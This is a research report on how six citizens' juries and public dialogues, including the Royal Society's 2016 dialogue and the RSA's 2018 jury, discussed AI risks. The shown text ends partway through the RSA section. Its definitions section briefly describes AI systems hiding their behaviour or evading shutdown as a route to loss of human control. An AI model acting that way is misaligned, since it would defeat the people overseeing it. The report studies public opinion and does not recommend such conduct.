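# Which AI risks six citizens' juries and public dialogues discussed, 2016 to 2024

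## What counts as discussing loss of control or extinction

Citizens' juries, public dialogues and deliberative polls are ways to find out what members of the public think about a subject after they have heard from specialists, questioned them and discussed the subject with one another. An opinion poll records what people think without this preparation.

Six well-known citizens' juries and public dialogues, five of them British, discussed artificial intelligence (AI) between 2016 and 2024. Some asked participants to answer a question the organiser had chosen in advance, and others gave them a broader task.

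| Project | Year | Organiser | People | Set question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning dialogue | 2016 | Royal Society | 73 in workshops and discussion groups | None; people discussed the potential and risks of machine learning |
| Forum for Ethical AI jury | 2018 | RSA, with funding from DeepMind | 25–29 | "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" |
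| Juries on explaining AI decisions | 2019 | Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and partners | 36, in two juries | "Should AI systems give an explanation, even if that results in less accurate decisions?" |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | 2020 | Ada Lovelace Institute | 50 | "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometric technologies?" |
| People's Panel on AI | 2023 | Connected by Data | 11 | None; the panel summed up what it had learned and made recommendations |
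| Community Forums | Since 2022 | Meta | Over 1,500 in the 2023 forum on AI chatbots | None; people rated proposals |

The Royal Society is the UK's national academy of sciences. The RSA (Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce) is a separate charity. DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. The ICO regulates data protection in the UK. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Connected by Data are independent bodies that work on data and AI policy. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. An automated decision system is a computer system, with or without AI, that makes or informs a decision about a person or business. Biometric technologies identify people by their faces, voices, fingerprints or other bodily data.

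All three set questions are about how a technology should be used, not whether AI might escape human control or kill everyone. If participants discussed those possibilities, someone raised them in another way, and identifying who did requires some knowledge of how the formats work.

### How the formats work, and who decides what participants see

The citizens' jury has the strictest rules of the three. The Jefferson Center, an American non-profit, developed it in the 1970s. Members are chosen to reflect the population, and they hear witnesses and answer a set question, much like a jury in court. A citizens' jury usually has 12 to 24 people and lasts two to seven days, according to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*.

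The ICO's juries followed the pattern closely, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. From 451 applicants, the organisers picked 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry so that each group roughly matched the census for age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the national spread of opinion on fully automated decisions. Over five days the jurors heard and questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position. They then worked through four scenarios in small groups and voted anonymously on each.

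In a public dialogue, facilitators run workshops where people discuss a technology with information and experts available. Researchers then write up the range of views, and participants usually don't reach a verdict. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) reports that recruiters for the Royal Society's dialogue approached people in the street and filled quotas for age, ethnicity and social background. The main groups, in London and Birmingham, met for a Friday evening and a full Saturday. Facilitators took them through case studies in eight areas, from cancer screening to computer-written poetry.

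Two of the six projects fall between these formats. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How to make a Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) places the council midway between a jury of 20 to 30 people and a citizens' assembly of 100 or more. Like a jury, the council had a set question, and it had around 60 hours to answer it. The People's Panel was the size of a small jury. Its organisers promised a "verdict on AI" (Connected by Data, *People's Panel on AI*, 2023) but did not tie it to a single question.

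The deliberative poll is closer to survey research. Data Justice Lab (2022), a research group at Cardiff University, lists it with juries and dialogues as a kind of "mini-public", a cross-section of the population that meets to deliberate. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, proposed it in 1988. Researchers survey a sample of people, send them briefing material, have them talk in small groups and question a panel of experts, and then repeat the survey. The main result is a set of percentages from before and after the discussions. Meta's forums follow this model.

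In every format, the organiser decides most of what participants see. The RSA's jurors heard 24 expert witnesses, whom the RSA chose with help from an independent advisory group that it had also chosen. For the ICO, a contractor wrote the scenarios with input from the bodies that had commissioned the juries, and a panel of three outsiders reviewed all the materials. The People's Panel was unusual because much of its briefing material came from conference programmes that other people had put together. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* recounts that panel members attended sessions of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the government's AI Safety Summit, and watched the summit's livestream.

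Organisers try to be fair, but only between the possible answers to one question. The Ada Lovelace Institute decided that neutral material was impossible, because its own staff would have to interpret the evidence to present it. Instead, it invited speakers with a range of known viewpoints to address the council and let members question them. The ICO's outside panel checked whether the materials favoured accuracy or explainability, meaning how far the reasons for a system's decision can be given in terms people understand. A panel with that job had no reason to object that the materials left out extinction.

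Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) make the point more strongly in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, arguing that experts and facilitators always help to shape what jurors conclude. In their own one-day jury of 12 people, two of the three researchers served as the experts and the third as facilitator. They cite the ICO's acknowledgement that stressing the accuracy of AI systems, without their limitations, may have led its jurors to trust them, and the RSA's statement that jury discussions tend to be "framed from the top down". A topic's absence from a jury may therefore reflect the programme more than the jurors, though the results still have value.

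### What the two terms mean

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, such as hiding their behaviour or evading shutdown, and a propensity to use them that way. People would also have to deploy the systems where they had the opportunity to do so. Some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time.

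Bengio and colleagues apply this only to what they call active loss of control. They distinguish it from a passive kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that human control erodes without any system evading anyone. The distinction is useful for reading public discussions, because "we're becoming too dependent on it" is a common complaint and differs from "it won't let us turn it off".

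Other definitions are looser or stricter. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of them and found disagreement over how capable the AI must be and whether people could ever get control back. They propose three degrees:

- *deviation*, which causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain;
- *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain;
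- *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as can be, such as the extinction of humanity.

The definition of loss of control affects which jurors' remarks count as discussing it. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, extends the term to a system that deviates from rules its operators have set. Under that definition, a juror who complained about a rude customer-service chatbot would be discussing loss of control. If only the strict degree counted, even a juror's description of machines seizing a power grid for a month would be excluded.

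A plain definition between these extremes suits remarks by non-specialists. Loss of control means that AI systems act against what people want and people can no longer correct or stop them. Extinction risk means the possibility that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans. The rude chatbot falls outside the first definition because its owners can switch it off. The month-long seizure of the grid falls inside it if nobody could end it sooner. The two ideas overlap, but either could happen without the other. An AI system could escape control and do enormous damage without killing everyone, and a person could in principle use a fully controlled AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone.

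Loss of control and extinction were both publicly discussed before the Royal Society's participants met in March 2016. Bengio and colleagues trace the worry about control to three founders of computing: Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in 1965. It reached a wide audience in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines cleverer than people might destroy them, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, released an open letter on keeping AI beneficial, which thousands of people signed. The warnings became far more prominent in 2023, a few months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. On 22 March the same institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, citing the loss of control of civilisation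 as a danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

So a juror in 2018 could have met either idea in a newspaper or at the cinema. In Ipsos MORI's early 2016 survey, 21% of those who had heard of some machine learning technology named entertainment, including science fiction, as a source. By November 2023, the people who ran the leading AI companies had voiced the same ideas.

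### Sorting what people said

Remarks about humans, machines and control fall into four kinds.

| Kind of statement | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| Oversight of one system | A wish that a person can check, override or answer for a particular AI application |
| General takeover worry | A fear that machines will dominate, or that people are handing them too much, with no account of how |
| Loss of control | AI systems acting against what people want in ways that people can no longer correct or stop |
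| Extinction risk | The possibility that AI leads to the death of all or nearly all humans |

The most common mistake would be to read a wish for oversight as a fear of losing control. People who want a doctor to confirm a computer's diagnosis want human control, but they are worried about a wrong diagnosis and assume the doctor can overrule the computer. Remarks about becoming too dependent on AI, a passive way of losing control, normally belong with the general worry about AI taking over.

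It also matters how a topic entered the discussion. The set question, the briefing material or a facilitator's question may have introduced it. Briefing material covers all the documents, case studies, videos and speakers' talks that the organiser provides for people to learn from. If none of these had introduced the topic, the participant's statement is an unprompted remark. Authors often print a quotation without recording what came before it, which leaves the source of the topic unclear. An unprompted remark is evidence of what the participant already had in mind, whereas a reply to a speaker who has just described human extinction is evidence of how people respond to that speaker. In the second case, whoever put the speaker on the programme should be credited with raising the topic.

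In one invented example, a facilitator asks who should make the final decision about a cancer scan, and a participant replies, "The consultant should always have the last word." This counts as oversight of one system, prompted by the facilitator. In another, somebody says after a talk, "So that professor thinks it could finish us all off." This counts as extinction risk, prompted by the briefing material. The label means only that the topic came up, so it applies whether the participant is alarmed or scoffing.

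The third remark, "If it keeps teaching itself, do we get to a point where we can't pull the plug?", is harder to classify. It includes a rough account of how things go wrong, in which the system teaches itself and people end up unable to stop it. That is more than a general takeover worry contains. But the participant never mentions the machine doing anything unwelcome, and might be thinking of a hospital that can no longer run without its software. Wanting to pull the plug does suggest that something unwelcome has happened, so the remark counts as loss of control, but as a borderline case. If the participant had only asked, "Where does it stop, if it keeps teaching itself?", the remark would be a general takeover worry. If the quotation appeared with nothing about the conversation around it, its source would be unclear, however spontaneous it sounded.

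### What the organisers' reports can prove

Nearly all the evidence about these discussions comes from write-ups by the organisers or their contractors, who were not trying to log every topic. They select quotations, rarely publish transcripts and often avoid counting how many people held a view. Ipsos MORI's researchers, for example, say they aimed to convey how strongly people felt about a point rather than how many expressed it. They used words such as "some" and "many" only as rough indications, and picked quotations to illustrate key points. *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (Peppin, 2021) uses quotations from the workshop transcripts, some lightly edited for readability. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (2023) reports that when the panel finished, its lead facilitator called the recommendations "just the tip of the iceberg". The team still had four days of notes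 to collate.

The exact numbers available come from questions the organisers asked. The ICO's researchers counted every vote, but participants were voting on how much explanations matter and which of three imagined systems they preferred. The researchers recorded and transcribed the plenary sessions, but for the small groups they relied on observers' notes and the groups' own written points. A deliberative poll gives percentages only for the proposals in its survey.

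The reports therefore show how many projects a topic appears in, but not how long people spent on it. One clear quotation is enough to establish that a topic came up. If a report doesn't mention a topic, perhaps nobody raised it, or perhaps somebody did and the group moved on. Some reports include topics that participants brought up unprompted, and the absence of extinction from these is stronger evidence that nobody raised it than its absence from a report that gives only the answers to a set question. Ipsos MORI, for example, noted that subjects outside the dialogue's main scope, such as robotics and employment, arose spontaneously, and kept some of them as examples.

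Mentions also differ in weight. A quotation shows that one person said something once and that an author chose to print it. A finding carries more weight because the author judged that a theme ran through the discussions, and in the RSA's case the jurors had agreed the summaries on which the final report drew. A recommendation carries the most weight, since participants settled on it together and addressed it to people with power; Peppin treats the council's recommendations as its key findings. But recommendations are also the least likely to include side topics, because participants write them to answer the question they were given. A jury asked about explanations could discuss loss of control for an hour and then make recommendations only about improving explanations.

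## The Royal Society dialogue on machine learning, 2016

The Royal Society's dialogue, the first of the six projects, was about machine learning, a way of programming computers to find patterns in data and improve with practice instead of following fixed instructions. Participants had no set question to answer, so they could stray from the subject more freely than a jury could. They often did, mostly to talk about jobs and personal data. Ipsos MORI, the research company that ran the dialogue, reported no remarks about human extinction. Its account also quotes nobody describing machines that people can no longer correct or stop, although one participant in Birmingham described part of that problem.

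### Who took part and what they discussed

The research began with a survey of 978 people, interviewed in their homes across Great Britain between 22 January and 8 February 2016. Only 9% had heard of machine learning, although 89% had heard of at least one of eight uses of it, such as computers that recognise speech.

In March, 28 people attended a weekend workshop in London and 27 attended one in Birmingham. Shorter evening groups met in Oxford and Huddersfield. Recruiters chose the ten people in Oxford because they were familiar with technology, and the eight in Huddersfield because they relied heavily on services such as healthcare and employment support. Members of the Royal Society's machine learning Working Group also took part in the discussions, according to *Machine learning* (2017), the Society's short summary of the findings.

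Lastly, 244 people signed up for an online community, which ran five weeks of activities over three months. Most came through a specialist recruitment company and all had volunteered, so Ipsos MORI warns that they were probably more interested in the subject than the general public. Moderators used the online stage largely to explore people's concerns, whereas the workshops gave benefits and risks more equal time.

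The Society limited the project to current uses of machine learning and those likely within five to ten years, which left no obvious place for discussing machines cleverer than people. *People and machines* (2016), the Society's account of the dialogue written for machine learning researchers, gives the same time frame. It describes the public's main questions as why people use the technology, for what purpose, and who gains or loses.

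Participants spent most of the workshop time on eight case studies, which covered health, social care, marketing, transport, finance, crime, education and art. For health, they read about a Stanford model that measured 6,642 features of breast cancer tissue and predicted patients' outcomes better than people could. For art, they watched a video with one poem by a computer and one by Gertrude Stein, and guessed which was which. Most thought a person had written the computer's poem.

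Ipsos MORI's list of topics not covered in detail includes robotics, employment, drones and automated decisions within government. Participants raised robotics and employment anyway. Many first took "machine learning" to mean robots that learn, and the effect on jobs was a repeated concern. Loss of control and extinction are not on the list, even as topics the organisers had decided to leave out.

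### The risks participants described

Ipsos MORI grouped participants' worries under four headings: harm, replacement, depersonalisation and restriction.

Participants mostly took harm to mean physical injury. They rated driverless cars as the greatest risk to society of all the case studies, and one Londoner asked how a car could learn to deal with an accident without having one. The Birmingham group compared an imaginary future in which human drivers caused 1,000 deaths a year with one in which malfunctioning driverless cars caused 500. Many participants still wanted an assurance that driverless cars would cause no accidents. Participants worried less about medical diagnosis, where a mistake could also be serious, because they expected experienced doctors to check the results.

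The fear of replacement was mainly about work. Participants pointed to supermarket self-checkouts and expected machine learning to reach skilled jobs too, because it could do so many kinds of task. Some feared mass unemployment. Others worried that people would lose skills they no longer practised, as they already had with reading maps and remembering phone numbers.

Depersonalisation covered the loss of human contact and of activities people valued. Participants imagined a visit to the doctor becoming a visit to a room with a computer in it. A Birmingham participant who had written about losing a house said that poetry "saved me", and objected to machines producing it. Some of the more cautious people predicted that the technology would keep spreading until it took over enjoyable activities such as driving.

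The last heading, restriction, was about machines putting people in the wrong category and limiting their choices. In Oxford, a participant feared that a computer's diagnosis of depression would affect a person's career and driving licence. In London, a participant imagined a system that used children's data to allocate their courses and decide their future careers. The organisers prompted some of this discussion by explaining that an algorithm trained mainly on photographs of white people could mislabel everyone else. Participants then discussed whether predictive policing would unfairly target particular groups, though they had already raised worries about wrong labels before reaching that case study.

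Participants raised privacy throughout, although it wasn't the focus of the research. One person in Birmingham wondered whether a patient might be refused a liver transplant because her fridge had recorded that she always kept alcohol in it. Someone in Huddersfield worried that a supermarket could pass loyalty-card data to a doctor and that this could affect insurance. Participants wanted strict rules against companies selling or sharing data for new purposes, though they generally made an exception for research by universities and charities.

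The researchers recorded digressions like these, so they would probably have recorded a common worry about extinction too, although they could have left out a single remark.

The discussions of health, social care and marketing contain nothing about machines dominating people. The nearest passage is one group's picture of a future surgery where a full-body scanner finds everything wrong with a patient and no human is involved. The group raised this spontaneously, but they worried about "watered down" care.

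### The remarks about control

Several passages do concern control, and they come from different places.

| Passage | Where it arose | Kind of statement | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people saw "relinquishing control to machines" as a risk to society | Workshops and groups, in the researchers' words | General takeover worry | Participants, while facilitators had them rate risks to society |
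| People are giving their responsibilities away to machines | London | General takeover worry | Unclear, though the participant was summing up the case studies |
| A machine that teaches itself might change the ethics people gave it | Birmingham | Just short of loss of control | Probably the participant, in a discussion of ethics |
| Nobody should give a robot "free rein" while people disagree about ethics | London | Oversight of one system | The participant, in a discussion of ethics |
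| Those in charge might prefer obedient robots to disobedient people | London | None of the four | Unclear, though no case study covered it |
| People should be able to override a machine at any time | Online community | Oversight of one system | Participants, in a discussion of what would reassure them |
| Cars might override the driver's controls | Workshop and online case studies | Oversight of one system | The organisers |

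The most alarming-sounding risk, "relinquishing control to machines", has little supporting detail. The phrase appears where Ipsos MORI's researchers explain that people meant different things by risk. Some thought about inaccurate results, some about injuries, and others about broader dangers such as giving up control or being replaced. The researchers treat this as a pattern in the discussions, but they don't quote anyone saying what would happen after people had given up control. The next quotation is from a Londoner who thought self-driving cars needed more human input than bus apps because a mistake could kill people.

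A similar phrase in the account of the online community clarifies the meaning. Participants there contrasted machine learning with everyday life, in which people weigh up risks for themselves. One wrote that with machine learning "it's the machine doing it", and that nobody knows how well or with what data. Giving up control here means letting a machine make a decision that a person used to make. This resembles an early, small-scale form of the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe. Nothing in the passage suggests that people couldn't take the decision back.

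The remark about responsibilities is similar. The London participant thought that all the subjects under discussion led people to hand their responsibilities to machines, and expected this to cause unemployment and a loss of skills. Some participants went further and feared that people would permanently lose the ability to question information and reach their own conclusions. They thought this would do the most damage if the technology then broke down. That would be a serious loss, but the harm would come from depending on machines that stop working, not from machines acting against people.

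#### The machine that teaches itself ethics

Towards the end of the events, the groups discussed ethics, including what safeguards people would need if machines made important decisions without them. Most participants doubted that a machine could behave ethically at all. One participant in Birmingham asked whether a machine that was learning ethics from people and also teaching itself might "transform the ethics into something you didn't expect".

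Unlike the general worries about takeover, this remark describes a mechanism. People try to give a machine certain values, the machine goes on learning, and it ends up with values they didn't intend. Researchers who worry about loss of control describe much the same process as one way it could begin. But loss of control also requires that people can no longer correct or stop the system, and the participant doesn't mention that. The people in charge might notice the change and retrain the machine. The remark therefore falls just short of the definition, though it comes closer than any other quotation from the dialogue.

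The participant probably thought of the idea that a machine could change its own values, since none of the case studies described it. But the organisers had planned the discussion of ethics, and they had introduced machine learning as technology that improves its own performance, which is a similar idea. Members of the Working Group also attended the dialogue events, and Ipsos MORI doesn't record what they said, so one of them could have raised the idea. Ipsos MORI uses the quotation to illustrate a different point, that people might not understand a machine's algorithms and so wouldn't understand the ethics it was using.

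Nobody in the published account takes the idea further. The discussion returned to keeping people involved, mainly for accountability. One Londoner said that a human was necessary because "you need someone to blame when it goes wrong". Another participant in London doubted that regulators would act in time, since they "can only regulate things when there's a problem". The participant didn't go on to say that acting after a problem appeared would be too late for a machine that nobody could stop.

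#### Obedient robots

The London participant who spoke about robots described the opposite of loss of control: robots would be dangerous because they would obey, and the people to fear were those giving the orders. The participant pointed out that machines do what they're told and people don't always, so anyone choosing between them might prefer "an obedient robot". Before long, the participant said, machines would be sending away anybody who spoke out against the system.

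According to Ipsos MORI, a small but vocal minority in every group suspected that governments and businesses wanted to use machine learning to control people. A few participants also thought predictive policing could lead towards a police state, and someone in Oxford compared supermarkets' product recommendations to Big Brother. More generally, participants tended to regard the technology as neutral and to worry about the motives of those using it.

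#### Overriding the machine

Participants in the online community wanted people to be able to override a machine "and take control at any time", which is the clearest request for human control in the study. They also wanted ethical governance and the involvement of human experts. They made these requests while discussing what might ease their concerns, so the moderators had introduced the subject of safeguards.

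The organisers' case study on transport had also introduced the reverse idea, of cars that might override a driver's controls, for instance by braking. Almost twice as many participants were uncomfortable travelling in a driverless car or taxi as were uncomfortable driving a car that could brake against their wishes. They objected to depending on a machine's judgement when something unexpected happened on the road. When participants asked for an override, they assumed it would work, whereas the worry about loss of control starts from the possibility that it wouldn't.

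#### Doubts about what machines could do

Participants more often thought machines would be too limited than too powerful. One person in Birmingham said there was "no way on this earth" that a computer could learn to make its own decisions. Others argued that human behaviour was too unpredictable for a machine to understand. In a discussion of diagnosing mental illness, a Huddersfield participant said a computer might notice slurred speech but miss the smell of brandy.

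This scepticism explains much of the concern about restriction, since a machine that doesn't understand people will put them in the wrong category. It also leaves little reason to fear that a machine could outwit anyone. Participants usually used the phrase "taking over" in a modest sense. An Oxford participant who said that machines were taking over was talking about jobs and gave Tesco as an example. An online participant wrote "TAKE OVER" about robots replacing human contact for patients. The account doesn't mention the *Terminator* films, which came up in the RSA's jury two years later.

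### The military robots that the workshops left out

The survey and the workshops each used eight examples of machine learning, but the lists differed. The percentages below are the shares of survey respondents who thought an application had more benefits than risks, or the reverse. The rest thought the two were equal or didn't know.

| Area | Example in the survey | More benefit | More risk | Example in the workshops |
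|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Facial recognition on CCTV | 61% | 15% | Predicting crime patterns |
| General | Computers that recognise speech and answer questions | 54% | 13% | None |
| Health | Computers that analyse medical records | 40% | 30% | Cancer screening; analysing voices for signs of illness |
| Social care | Robots that adapt to the home | 38% | 28% | Robots that adapt to the home |
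| Transport | Driverless vehicles | 27% | 45% | Driverless vehicles |
| Marketing | Adverts based on web browsing | 24% | 28% | Tailored adverts and product predictions |
| Military | Robots that make their own decisions | 22% | 48% | None |
| Finance | Computers that invest in the stock market | 18% | 41% | Detecting fraud; warning of low balances |
| Education | None | – | – | Tailored online learning |
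| Art | None | – | – | Computer-written poetry |

Robots "which can make their own decisions" and serve in the armed forces caused the most concern. Of those surveyed, 48% saw more risk than benefit, and 27% thought the risks were much bigger, the highest figure for any example. This was also the only example that better-off people viewed more negatively than others did. In the top social grades, 56% thought the risks were greater, compared with 37% in the lowest.

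A month later, the workshops had no military case study, and none of the nine case studies for the online community covered the military either. Ipsos MORI gives no specific reason for this, beyond listing robotics and drones among the topics that the dialogue didn't cover in detail. Of the three applications that the public had judged most risky, only driverless vehicles appeared in the workshops unchanged. The finance example had changed from a computer that invested money to one that spotted fraud or warned customers about overspending.

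This omission matters more for loss of control than any other difference between the lists. If facilitators had presented an armed robot that makes its own decisions, somebody would almost certainly have asked how to stop it. The examples about poetry and low bank balances don't prompt that question. Participants might still have talked mainly about civilian deaths or about governments misusing the robots.

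For the same reason, the 48% doesn't measure concern about losing control. Interviewers asked only about the balance of risks and benefits, not what the risks were. Respondents may have been thinking of robots that shot the wrong people, or simply of war. Interviewers had also raised the general danger themselves, in an earlier question that mentioned "possible dangers if a computer makes a decision rather than a human".

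The survey also tested how much people valued human oversight. Interviewers told half the sample to imagine that a computer was investing their retirement savings with no human authorising its choices. They gave the other half the same story, except that an investment adviser approved or rejected each investment. In the first group, 24% were very or fairly comfortable and 44% were "not at all comfortable". In the second, the figures were 34% and 25%. People evidently valued the adviser's approval, though 62% of the second group were still uncomfortable. The interviewers introduced both the computer and the adviser, so the result shows how people respond when offered oversight of one system.

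Respondents rarely treated machines as independent actors. When interviewers asked who should bear most responsibility if machine learning went wrong, 32% chose the organisation using the machine, 20% the manufacturer and only 3% the machine itself.

*Scary Robots* (2019), a later paper on how the public responds to AI, classes the Royal Society's study with research on the risks and benefits of particular applications. That description fits both the survey and the workshops. People who judge applications one at a time can easily notice a dangerous car or an unfair diagnosis, but they have fewer chances to ask what might happen if machines in general became much more capable. When facilitators turned to general questions about ethics and regulation, participants found them difficult, partly because they had spent so long on separate examples.

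### Setting machine learning apart from artificial intelligence

The choice of subject may also have excluded some fears. Ipsos MORI reports that many participants at first compared machine learning with human learning and imagined robots. After some discussion, most were clear that machine learning was not "the same as artificial intelligence". They reasoned that it needs human input, because somebody has to program the machine and give it data.

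The Royal Society used the terms differently, describing machine learning as a branch of artificial intelligence. The survey's definition, in which computers make decisions "on their own" without ongoing instructions from a human, also gave machines more independence than participants did. It is unclear how the workshop participants arrived at their distinction, or whether a facilitator or an expert encouraged it.

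Distinguishing machine learning from AI could have had a considerable effect on what participants said. The public warnings of 2014 and 2015 were about AI, as were many of the films and books that people might have remembered. Participants who connected those stories with AI, and had just learned to think of machine learning as something else, would have had a good reason not to mention them, and might even have thought that doing so would show they had misunderstood the topic. The distinction may also have reassured people who arrived with such fears. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers didn't ask participants what they thought about AI as a separate subject.

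Participants' emphasis on human input also made loss of control harder to imagine. If a machine depends on people for its program and data, people appear to be in charge of it by definition. The Birmingham question about ethics challenges that assumption because it involves a machine that changes what people taught it.

When the Society published its policy report on machine learning in April 2017, some news coverage treated the question of human control as settled. IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?* listed "humans will always be in control" among its key points. It presented the Society's call for governments, academics and industry to work together as an antidote to scaremongering about AI. The wording was the news site's own, and it appeared a year after the workshops, so it can't have influenced participants.

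### The follow-up with young adults, 2017

The Society later commissioned a smaller qualitative study of "digital natives", people aged 18 to 29 who had grown up with digital technology. Kantar's *Science Education Tracker 2019* (2020), a survey report on young people and science, summarises the study as finding that they were more familiar with machine learning and viewed it more positively.

The Foundation for Science and Technology (2017), which held a meeting on machine learning that November, gives a slightly different summary. It says young people typically understood the technology intuitively, but their reactions ranged, as in the earlier dialogue, from comfort with technological advances to worry that machine learning challenged ideas of what it means to be human. This worry is closest to depersonalisation. Neither summary mentions a fear of machines taking over or causing human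 extinction, though summaries this short could easily omit an individual remark.

Claire Craig presented the Society's project at the same meeting. The slides, *Machine learning* (Craig, 2017), list "Who is in control?" among the questions people ask. The list appears beside the title of a 2014 report on innovation by the government's chief scientific adviser, so it probably refers to new technologies in general. The other questions include who benefits, who carries the risks and who pays. Alongside these, "who" most likely means which people or organisations, the same concern that the Londoner had expressed about obedient robots.

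## The RSA and DeepMind jury on automated decisions, 2018

In 2018 the RSA gave its jury a narrower subject than the Royal Society had given its participants two years earlier. The jurors had to decide when, if ever, it is appropriate to use automated decision systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or predicts whether a suspect will offend again. They talked mostly about bias, accuracy, accountability and jobs. Some also wondered how people could keep control of machines that teach themselves, and one asked whether the technology would be "Terminator-style". The jury included neither concern in its recommendations, and the RSA quotes nobody who spoke directly about human extinction.

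### One jury, described as several

People often refer to this project as a set of juries. The RSA said in an October 2019 press release that it "ran citizens' juries dealing with different contexts", and DeepMind also uses the plural on its web page *Safety and Ethics*. The plural probably comes from the original plan, since the RSA first announced a series of juries on AI in criminal justice and in democratic debate.

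In the end the RSA held only one jury, according to its final report, also from October 2019. The jury met over the weekend of 12 and 13 May 2018 and again on 2 June and 13 October, and the same people considered all the cases. A market research company recruited 29 jurors from across England and Wales, and each could earn £355 for attending every session. The RSA aimed for roughly equal numbers who felt positive, negative and neutral about technology, so some jurors probably arrived worried. Diane Beddoes, an independent facilitator, led the discussions with help from RSA staff.

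The RSA also held two short workshops on police facial recognition, in November 2018 and February 2019, for just over 20 young people from ethnic minorities, mostly men. They weren't jurors and didn't answer the jury's set question. The RSA met them separately because it feared that a jury resembling the whole population would drown out their experiences.

### From AI to automated decisions

The RSA had considered broader subjects. In the project's first report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Balaram, Greenham and Leonard listed five areas that needed ethical principles: AI safety, which they defined as ensuring that autonomous systems don't inadvertently harm society; malicious use; personal data; accountability for algorithms; and the effects of AI on wealth and power. They also mentioned driverless vehicles and autonomous weapons, which raised the question of how much power over human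 life to give AI. They thought all these issues could support a worthwhile public dialogue.

The RSA chose automated decision systems as the jury's topic, which falls under accountability. Loss of control would have fitted most easily under AI safety, though that heading also covers much smaller accidents. The RSA chose automated decisions partly because few members of the public knew how they were being used. Companies had used such systems for years, for example to set credit ratings, and public bodies were starting to try them for detecting tax fraud, rating schools and deploying police. The RSA also wanted practical conditions for using the technology, and thought a precise question would produce them more reliably than a general discussion of AI ethics.

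The RSA agreed this focus in consultation with its advisory group. The members included Beth Singler, an anthropologist who was working on a project about how people portray AI and the effects of those portrayals, according to the RSA's *Forum for Ethical AI* page.

Its chair, Simon Burall, later co-wrote *How to stimulate effective public engagement on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2019) for Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation in decisions. Specialists at its three roundtables similarly preferred to focus on particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring, because discussing AI in general led to an unfocused conversation. They also listed "AI now vs AI potential in future" among the choices organisers might face, and the RSA had chosen the former by focusing on systems already in use.

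The words "if any" in the set question allowed jurors to conclude that automated decision systems were never appropriate. But Balaram and colleagues limited the task further, writing that the jury would consider how public agencies could make the systems transparent, fair and accountable, and would not be "weighing in on whether these systems should be used". This left jurors little reason to discuss whether more powerful machines would be safe.

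#### What the survey asked

YouGov surveyed 2,074 UK adults for the RSA in April 2018. Only 32% knew about the use of AI in automated decision systems, and 60% opposed using such systems in the workplace or in criminal justice. When asked to pick their two greatest concerns, 61% chose AI's lack of empathy, 31% the weakening of people's responsibility for decisions, 26% inadequate oversight or regulation and 22% job losses. The options didn't include machines escaping human control, and only 1% picked "other".

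The 1% may understate how many people worried about more extreme risks. Involve's *Stimulating effective public debate on the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper for one of the roundtables, describes the RSA jury alongside a 2016 British Science Association survey in which 36% thought the development of AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. YouGov conducted both surveys but asked different questions. Someone who feared for humanity's survival might reasonably not mention it when asked about the problems of using a computer to help decide loans or benefit claims.

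### Recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice

The jurors spent much of their time on three areas where organisations were already using automated decision systems or trying them out.

An employment lawyer presenting the recruitment case explained that software can sort thousands of applications without getting tired or distracted, but can also learn an employer's prejudices. One product, HireVue, analysed candidates' voices and faces in video interviews and compared them with those of existing employees. Jurors doubted the science behind this. They also feared that software for a mainly white and male company would favour white men, and that its criteria would be too narrow to recognise a person who suited the job.

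Jurors were more comfortable with software that helped decide pay rises and promotions. One woman preferred the software to her employer's judgement because she believed her employer was discriminating against her over her age. The lawyer pointed out that a system for choosing whom to promote could also indicate whom to dismiss. Jurors wanted employers to disclose the criteria and give rejected candidates useful feedback. They also wanted an outside body to set guidelines and oversee the systems.

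For healthcare, Johan Ordish, a policy analyst at the PHG Foundation in Cambridge, described InnerEye, a program that highlights anatomy on medical scans to help doctors recognise and treat tumours. Jurors liked it, and the RSA attributes this largely to their trust in the National Health Service (NHS) and their awareness of its lack of money. Some still asked whether a cautious system would diagnose illness too often, or whether the NHS might use one to deny expensive treatment to older people. They also wanted assurances that insurers would never use their medical data against them.

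In October the organisers gave the jury a more controversial example, a system that would predict whether a patient would benefit from a treatment. Jurors now worried that some patients would lose out. "What if the ADS [automated decision system] is malfunctioning?" one asked. The jury insisted that someone capable of empathy should deliver such a decision, and that staff should be able to question the computer's conclusion. Jurors demanded human oversight more strongly in healthcare than in either of the other areas.

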